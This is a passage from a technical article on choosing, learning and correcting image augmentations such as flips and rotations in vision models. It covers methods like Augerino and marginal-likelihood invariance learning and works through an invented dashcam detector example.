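Average accuracy can conceal a failure in one group of images, so the final test is to calculate separate scores for each country, camera mounting or side of the body. This needs enough labelled images from every group. A familiar test set can also conceal large differences between models. Thapa and Karki's network and the earlier one were both about 99.7% accurate on the original Devanagari collection, but on another collection with the same characters they scored 78.9% and 24.0% respectively. The cause of that gap is unknown.

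A low score in one group doesn't identify the cause, since Boston and Singapore, for example, differ in more than the side of the road they drive on. Comparing the effect of training with flips in each city is more informative. If flips lower accuracy by 2 points in Boston and 9 points in Singapore, a general difference in difficulty is less likely to explain the extra 7-point loss. However, the difference between the two effects is less precise than either effect alone, with a standard error of about 2.4 points if each city's is 1.7.

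### Why heatmaps are not enough

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced an output, but not what information the model took from them. A classifier that has learned to ignore the direction of an arrow may still need the arrow to recognise the type of sign, so its heatmap could highlight the arrow as strongly as that of a classifier that uses the direction. In the Australian steering study, the network with the most attention on the left had the largest error.

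Changing the image gives stronger evidence. The jaguar researchers compared how well models recognized animals in pictures with the animal painted out and in pictures with the background removed. EVA-02 did better when it saw only the animal than when it saw only the background, yet it treated a photograph and its mirror image as almost identical. A model can therefore rely on the relevant part of a picture and still use left and right incorrectly.

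Such experiments need controls, because any disturbance may change an answer. Cui and colleagues mirrored only the codes that give the image encoder each patch's horizontal position, without moving any pixels. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then gave the same answer as for a flipped image on 93.2% of left-right questions. But because there were only two possible answers, random rearrangements of the codes also reversed many of them. The researchers therefore compared rearrangements that reversed the order of the two objects with those that preserved it. Answers changed more often when the order was reversed, by 19 to 31 percentage points depending on the model, which is better evidence that the codes convey direction.

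## Choosing, learning and correcting augmentations

A developer can settle most augmentation choices before training by asking three questions about each transformation:

1. Do images like the transformed copies occur where the model will be used, and about as often as the originals?
2. Is the correct label for a copy the original label, a new one that follows from it by a known rule, or neither?
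3. Does the usual orientation, position or size of things help the model do its task?

The second answer determines the label of each copy. The other two determine how often the software should make copies.

| Copies in use | Correct label | Does the usual arrangement help? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| About as common as the originals | Unchanged | Doesn't matter | Keep the transformation |
| About as common as the originals | Follows a known rule | Doesn't matter | Keep it and transform the label |
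| Common only for some axes, classes or captions | Known for those | Doesn't matter | Restrict it to those |
| Rare or absent | Known | No | Keep it if a comparison run shows a benefit |
| Rare or absent | Known | Yes | Lower the probability or remove it |
| Any | None | Any | Remove it |

Lawrence and colleagues' metrics m and t can help answer the first and third questions, but only if the developer calculates them on images from where the model will be used.

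Restricting a transformation by axis worked for the jaw scans, and the skip and rewrite rules do the same for captions. Restricting by class is harder because a transformed copy from one class can look like another class. In the German benchmark, the "keep right" and "keep left" signs both have to stay unflipped. If the software flipped only the "keep right" signs, with q = 0.5 and unchanged labels, each pass through the data would contain about 1,035 left-pointing arrows labelled "keep right" and 300 correctly labelled "keep left".

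Lowering the flip probability doesn't make wrong labels safe either. "Keep left" makes up 12.7% of this pair, so by the earlier rule a flip probability of 0.15 is enough to make a classifier misread it. A low probability makes more sense when the labels are right but images like the flipped copies are rare in use. In the invented sign example with a 60 to 40 split, flipping with swapped labels at q = 0.1 lowers the share of "keep left" only from 60% to 58%, so the model still guesses the more common sign on a blurred photograph.

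### An invented example: a dashcam detector

In this invented example, a company has 200,000 labelled dashcam pictures from a country with right-hand traffic and 4,000 from a country with left-hand traffic, where it plans to sell its detector. The detector draws boxes around vehicles, pedestrians and road signs, names each sign, and marks each vehicle as oncoming or not. The camera's bracket can tilt sideways by up to 1°.

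| Transformation | Copies in the new country | Correct label | Does the usual arrangement help? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping right-hand-traffic pictures, for vehicles and pedestrians | Common, apart from lettering | Boxes move, "oncoming" stays | Yes, oncoming traffic keeps to one side | Flip every picture (q = 1) |
| Flipping left-hand-traffic pictures | Rare | Boxes move, "oncoming" stays | Yes, for the same reason | Never flip |
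| Flipping signs | Common for some designs only | Often none | Yes, for arrows and lettering | Exclude signs in flipped pictures |
| Rotation by up to 1° | Common | Boxes adjust | Hardly | Keep |
| Larger rotations and vertical flips | Absent | Boxes adjust or move | Yes, the road is at the bottom | Remove |
| Rescaling by 0.8 to 1.2 | Common, since traffic appears at many distances | Boxes rescale | Slightly | Keep |

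The usual flip probability of 0.5 would be wrong for both sets of pictures, because it would leave half the right-hand-traffic pictures unflipped and flip half the left-hand-traffic ones into the wrong convention.

The signs need extra care because most pictures contain both signs and vehicles. The company can use each right-hand-traffic picture twice, flipped for vehicles and pedestrians and unflipped for signs. The loss should ignore the areas around signs in the flipped copy and around vehicles and pedestrians in the unflipped copy. Deleting only their boxes would teach the detector that these objects are background.

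Signs that exist only in the new country must come from the 4,000 local pictures. The company should reserve some of the local drives for testing and compare this plan with training without flips, because the flipped pictures contain backwards lettering that occurs in neither country.

### Learning a range of transformations

Developers can also let training choose the transformations. Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, introduced Augerino, which learns how widely to transform images while it trains the network. For rotations, the software draws a random number ε between −1 and 1 and turns the image by θε, so θ is the largest angle in either direction. Because the angle changes smoothly with θ, training can adjust θ in the same way as a weight. The loss on one image is

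L(w, θ) = 𝔼 [ ℓ( f(R x), y ) ] − λθ²,

where R is the rotation by θε, 𝔼 is the average over ε, and λ sets the size of a reward for wide ranges. Without the reward, training would have no reason to widen the range, because fitting rotated images is never easier than fitting the originals alone.

For example, small rotations leave a handwritten 6 recognisable, so the first term hardly changes and the reward increases θ. Once the rotated 6 starts to look like a 9, the first term rises sharply and θ stops growing. To make a prediction, Augerino averages the network's outputs over several transformed copies of the image.

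Benton and colleagues tested this with pictures of two video-game characters, where each label gave the character and whether it was upright or upside down. They tilted the pictures by up to 45°, and Augerino learned a range close to that. When the task was to predict how far a face had been rotated, the learned range shrank to 0.003 radians, which is almost zero.

On CIFAR-10, Augerino reached 93.81% accuracy, compared with 92.64% for a fixed set of augmentations that included flips and crops, and 90.60% for no augmentation. It averaged four transformed copies of each image during training. With one copy, its accuracy was 92.22%, slightly below the fixed set, so the learned range alone doesn't explain the gain over the fixed set.

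Benton and colleagues found that the value of λ made little difference, but later work raises doubts about the reward. *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022) presents AugNet, a related method that also found the correct range for the game characters. It missed that range when the researchers replaced their own reward with Augerino's.

### Why Augerino can't learn whether to flip

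For images, Augerino combines six basic changes: horizontal and vertical shifts, rotation, horizontal and vertical stretching, and shear. Each can grow gradually from no change. This version of Augerino can't produce a mirror image, however wide its ranges become, because gradually squeezing an image until it comes out mirrored would first reduce it to a line.

One could learn the flip probability q instead. If A is the average loss on the original images and B the average loss on their mirrored copies, the total is

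(1 − q)A + qB,

and raising q slightly changes it at a rate of B − A. In the 60 to 40 sign example with unchanged labels, a fully trained classifier at q = 0.2 has a cross-entropy loss of 0.22 on originals and 1.56 on mirrored copies. The large difference would push q down towards zero.

This signal disappears at q = 0.5 because the augmented data are then perfectly symmetric. The best classifier makes the same prediction for an image and its mirror image, so A equals B even though half the labels are wrong. A search should therefore start well below 0.5, because one that starts at this common default would get no signal to move away from it.

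### Different ranges for different classes

A single rotation range can be too wide for one class and too narrow for another. Mahan, Kvinge and Doster (2021), in *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs*, gave Augerino a separate range for each class. They rotated 6s and 9s from MNIST by at most 45° and the other digits by any angle. Ordinary Augerino learned a shared range of about 119° either way, which is far too wide for a 6. The version with separate ranges correctly classified 97.49% of similarly rotated test digits, compared with 96.90% for ordinary Augerino.

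In a second experiment, no digit was rotated by more than 60°, and ordinary Augerino did slightly better (98.55% versus 98.18%). The separate ranges are also harder to apply in practice because the class of a new image is unknown. Mahan and colleagues first classify the untransformed image and then use the range for the predicted class, so a wrong first prediction also leads to the wrong range.

The learned ranges were mostly wider than the rotations in the training data. The method learned a wide range even for 0s, which the researchers hadn't rotated, because a rotated 0 is still easy to recognise. The ranges therefore depend mainly on conflicts between labels, and only indirectly on how often an orientation occurs.

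### Selection by marginal likelihood

Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations*, replace the explicit reward with the marginal likelihood. This is the probability of the training labels averaged over all the weights the network could have had, with each set of weights counted according to how plausible it was before training. If η stands for the transformation ranges and D for the training data, it is

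p(D | η) = ∫ p(D | w, η) p(w) dw.

The calculation gives a higher score to a network that can fit the labels without very precise weights. Making a network rotation-invariant raises its score when rotation doesn't affect the labels, because the network can then fit them with less precision. If rotation does affect the labels, the invariant network fits them worse and its score falls. The developer can therefore choose the augmentation ranges without a separate validation set.

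No computer can evaluate this integral for a large network, so Immer and colleagues use an approximation around the trained weights w*:

log p(D | η) ≈ log p(D, w* | η) − ½ log | H / 2π |.

The first term measures the fit. In the second, H is a table of how sharply the fit deteriorates as the weights move away from w*, and |H| is its determinant. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full table has a trillion entries. The researchers approximate it with two smaller tables with two million entries in total. Training is still slower, roughly in proportion to the number of transformed copies of each image.

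The marginal-likelihood method, using a Wide ResNet network, classified 91.98% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 87.67% for Augerino and 85.17% without learned transformations. These scores aren't comparable with those of Benton and colleagues, who used different networks and training. On fully rotated clothing pictures, a simple network scored 77.6% without learned transformations, 77.8% with Augerino and 87.4% with marginal likelihood, which suggests that Augerino had barely learned the rotation.

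The method sometimes chose the wrong transformation. After the researchers rescaled CIFAR-10 images equally in both directions, it learned to shift images instead. They suggest this happened because the method sets the horizontal and vertical ranges independently. It uses the same six basic transformations as Augerino, so it can't choose flips either.

### Choosing an augmentation for each image

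The right transformation can depend on the individual picture. Changing a yellow leaf to green leaves it a leaf, but the same change turns a lemon into a lime. Miao, Rainforth and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Instance-Specific Augmentations by Capturing Local Invariances*, train a second network that looks at each image x and chooses a probability distribution over transformations. Both networks minimise

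𝔼 [ ℓ( f(Tx), y ) ] − λH(x),

where T is a transformation drawn from that distribution and H(x) is its entropy, a measure of variety. The software raises λ if the average variety falls below a chosen minimum and lowers it if the variety exceeds a maximum. For crops, the second network assigns a probability to each of many possible windows, so it can favour the part of a picture that contains the labelled object.

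The table gives mean accuracy over ten training runs on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs. The methods with crops averaged the outputs for 50 crops of each test image.

| Choice of crops | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.06% |
| Random | 64.49% |
| Learned, shared by all images | 63.20% |
| Learned for each class | 60.55% |
| Learned for each image | 66.02% |

Learning one augmentation distribution per class did worse than sharing one across all images. Miao and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training and testing, which arose because they had to use random crops for test images whose class was unknown. Mahan and colleagues avoided that mismatch by predicting the class first.

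The method also works with an already trained classifier. The researchers left a ResNet-50 unchanged and trained only the network that chooses crops. Averaging over ten chosen crops raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.43% to 81.18%, whereas ten random crops lowered it to 79.60%.

Wang and colleagues describe class-specific and per-image augmentation as ways to keep correct and extrinsic symmetries while avoiding incorrect ones. The reward for variety needs care with flips because entropy is highest at q = 0.5, and only a higher loss on mirrored images would keep the second network from choosing that value.

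### Architectures that prefer a symmetry

Augmentation remains the most common way to encourage an approximate symmetry, according to *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026). Designers can also build a preference for the symmetry into the network. *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-based Regularisation* (2026) describes a 2021 design that adds a small pathway without the symmetry to an exactly symmetric network. Training penalizes that pathway's weights, so the network uses it only when it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

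For example, the row of filter weights (3, 0, 1) is the sum of a part that stays the same after a flip, (2, 0, 2), and a part that changes sign, (1, 0, −1). Penalising only the second part pushes the network towards flip-symmetric filters but still lets it distinguish left from right when the data require it.

*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) measures the effect in a simulated world with rotational symmetry, which the researchers break by adding a term along one fixed axis. The table gives the relative squared error in two dimensions for orientations that the training data covered.

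| Network | Error without the added term | Error with it, at strength 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact symmetry | 0.0026 | 0.1424 |
| Extra pathway, penalty of 1 | 0.0009 | 0.0362 |
| Extra pathway, penalty of 0.01 | About 0.001 | About 0.001 |
| No built-in symmetry | About 0.003 | About 0.003 |

The exactly symmetric network could not represent the added term with any choice of weights, so its error rose about 55-fold. A strong penalty also left a large error, while a weak penalty removed it. An ordinary network handled the change almost as well as the weakly penalised one. The table doesn't measure the benefit of exact symmetry, which, as the paper's title indicates, is generalisation to orientations absent from training.

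The right strength for the preference also depends on the amount of data. *The Symmetry Budget* (2026) frames this as choosing which transformations an architecture should treat alike, given n training examples and a symmetry that fails by an amount ε. Earlier work had shown that a nearly true symmetry helps and a badly false one hurts, but not how quickly the best choice changes with n.

Several methods try to adjust the preference for symmetry more finely. *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (2026) learns from data how much to relax the symmetry in each layer. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) gives the developer a setting between 0, for exact symmetry, and 1, for none. On MNIST, the resulting network's outputs changed less under rotation than those of a network with an extra pathway, and its combined accuracy was higher. Smets, Bellaard and Wils (2026), in *Symmetry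 Fingerprinting with Geometric Learnable Invariants Transformers*, start with a list of candidate symmetries, keep the suitable ones during training, and measure how strongly the network follows each.

### Turning each input to a preferred orientation

Canonicalization converts every input to a standard orientation before the network processes it. For example, software can mirror images of Australian roads for an American driving model, using the side that traffic drives on to decide whether to flip. When the orientation isn't known from other information, the software has to infer it from the image. A small change in the image can then make it choose a very different orientation, which can make training unstable.

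Lin and Levie (2025), in *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks*, let the classifier influence the choice. To judge whether a picture shows a horse, the software looks for the rotation at which the "horse" score is highest. It repeats this for every class and picks the class with the highest maximum:

score of class j = max over rotations R of Ψⱼ(Rx),

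where Ψⱼ(x) is the network's ordinary score for class j. In practice, the software tries a limited number of rotations, keeps the best and refines it with a few small adjustments. Lin and Levie prove that these maximum scores change continuously with the input. The classifier can still learn that a horse's head belongs above its legs, which a network trained on all orientations equally can't rely on.

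Their version of the DGCNN network correctly classified 91.6% of ModelNet40 test objects when every object was randomly rotated. The same network scored 89.0% when trained on a set enlarged with rotated copies, and a version with built-in rotation symmetry scored 90.2%.

Adaptive canonicalization doesn't suit labels that depend on orientation. When the transformations are flips, the "keep left" score is the larger of the network's scores for the image and its mirror image, so both images get the same score. Lin and Levie prove more generally that the output can't change under the chosen transformations. The ModelNet40 test measured only the case where this invariance is desirable. When objects keep their usual alignment, as in the experiment by Lawrence and colleagues, discarding orientation can reduce accuracy.

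### Symmetries that hold in training but not in use

All these methods learn from training data, and Smets and colleagues say their network keeps the symmetries "appropriate given the training data". If the training data contain a symmetry that the deployment distribution lacks, those data provide no evidence against it.

Suppose two companies use Augerino to train models on the same collection of forms, scanned at every angle. Once deployed, one model will receive forms at every angle and the other only upright ones. Given the same settings and random choices, Augerino learns the same range of rotations for both, although a wide range may suit only the first.

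Conversely, if the camera was always level in training, a method may learn to rely on a fixed horizon even though drivers will mount the camera at different angles. Selecting augmentations on a validation set doesn't help if that set comes from the same source as the training data.

A developer often knows the facts that the training data lack, such as which side traffic keeps to or how high the camera sits. The decision order uses these facts directly, and a learned method can then set the remaining ranges, such as a few degrees of tilt. When nobody knows how the model will be used, a person choosing augmentations by hand may guess wrong, just as a learned method may.

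Unlabelled images from the place of use can also help show whether a transformation brings the training data closer to the deployment data. A developer could train one classifier to tell these images from the original training images and another to tell them from the transformed copies. If the second classifier is less accurate, the transformation has brought the data closer. This test has limited use when the training and deployment images come from different countries, because camera traces, signs and scenery may let both classifiers score near 100%. A small labelled set from the new location allows a more direct test, since the developer can compare trained models on it.

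### Repairing a trained model

A developer who finds a false symmetry in a finished model has three main options. The table compares them.

| Repair | What it needs | What it can break | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Labelled images from the place of use | Accuracy in the original setting and on rare classes | Test on unseen drives or patients from both the old and new settings |
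| A new input, such as traffic side or focal length | A reliable value in use and training examples of each setting | Any output, if the value is wrong or outdated | Change only the input and check that the output changes correctly |
| Retraining | The original data, the training code and enough computing time | Classes that benefited from the removed augmentation | Compare several runs with and without the change |

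No published study seems to compare all three on the same model. The choice depends mainly on what the model has lost.

#### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually takes the least work if the model's internal features still contain the missing information. To check this, the developer can freeze the network and train a linear classifier on its features to distinguish mirror partners, such as "keep left" and "keep right". If the classifier works on new images, retraining the network's last layer may be enough. The image-text encoders described earlier often retained information about left and right that couldn't be retrieved using captions.

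If the linear classifier fails, earlier layers probably need to change too. If the architecture enforces the symmetry, fine-tuning can't help, because the two signs produce the same output for every setting of the weights. The developer has to change the architecture.

The harmful augmentation must be off during fine-tuning, or the model will learn the same fault again. Including some of the original data helps preserve what the model already does well. Fine-tuning has had mixed results so far. A few final epochs with milder crops didn't repair the harmed ImageNet classes, but training on local footage lowered the Australian steering errors.

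#### Adding an input

Giving a flip-invariant classifier the traffic side as an extra input can resolve ambiguous road images, but the classifier still can't tell a left arrow from a right one. Within any one country, the traffic side is the same for both arrows, so the classifier gives them the same answer.

*Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) describes a growing use of extra inputs to control how strictly a network follows a symmetry. To add such an input to a trained network, the developer can start the new input's weights at zero, so that the outputs don't change at first, and then continue training.

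When a model receives settings such as traffic side or focal length along with an image, augmentation must change those settings to match the new image. A flipped picture from a right-hand-traffic country needs the setting "left-hand", and an enlarged picture needs a longer focal length. If every left-hand example is a flipped picture, the setting always appears with backwards lettering. The model may then behave unpredictably when it receives "left-hand" and readable signs, so its training data needs some real pictures of left-hand traffic.

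The developer should also test the model with deliberately wrong values, because outdated camera intrinsics can cancel the benefit of supplying them, as they did in the zoom tests. When cameras differ, converting images or labels to a standard camera avoids adding an input to the model but still requires the correct focal length.

#### Retraining

Retraining is the most thorough repair because the new model never learns the false symmetry. It makes sense when the harmful augmentation affected many classes, when the features no longer separate mirror partners, or when the original labels need correcting. When retraining, it is better to change only the transformation at fault than to remove every augmentation, since mirroring the jaw scans along the two harmless axes seemed to help slightly. Where possible, the faulty transformation should be replaced with one that has correct labels.

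A model can also have too little symmetry. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* adapts pretrained vision models to respond more consistently to rotated images, which could help when a camera that used to be level now tilts.

Suppose the company in the invented dashcam example had already trained its detector with random flips but left the sign labels unchanged. If a linear classifier can still separate the arrow signs, the company can fine-tune on the local pictures, using the flip rules in the table. If it can't, retraining is safer. Adding an input that indicates the side of traffic would be worthwhile only if the same detector had to work in both countries.
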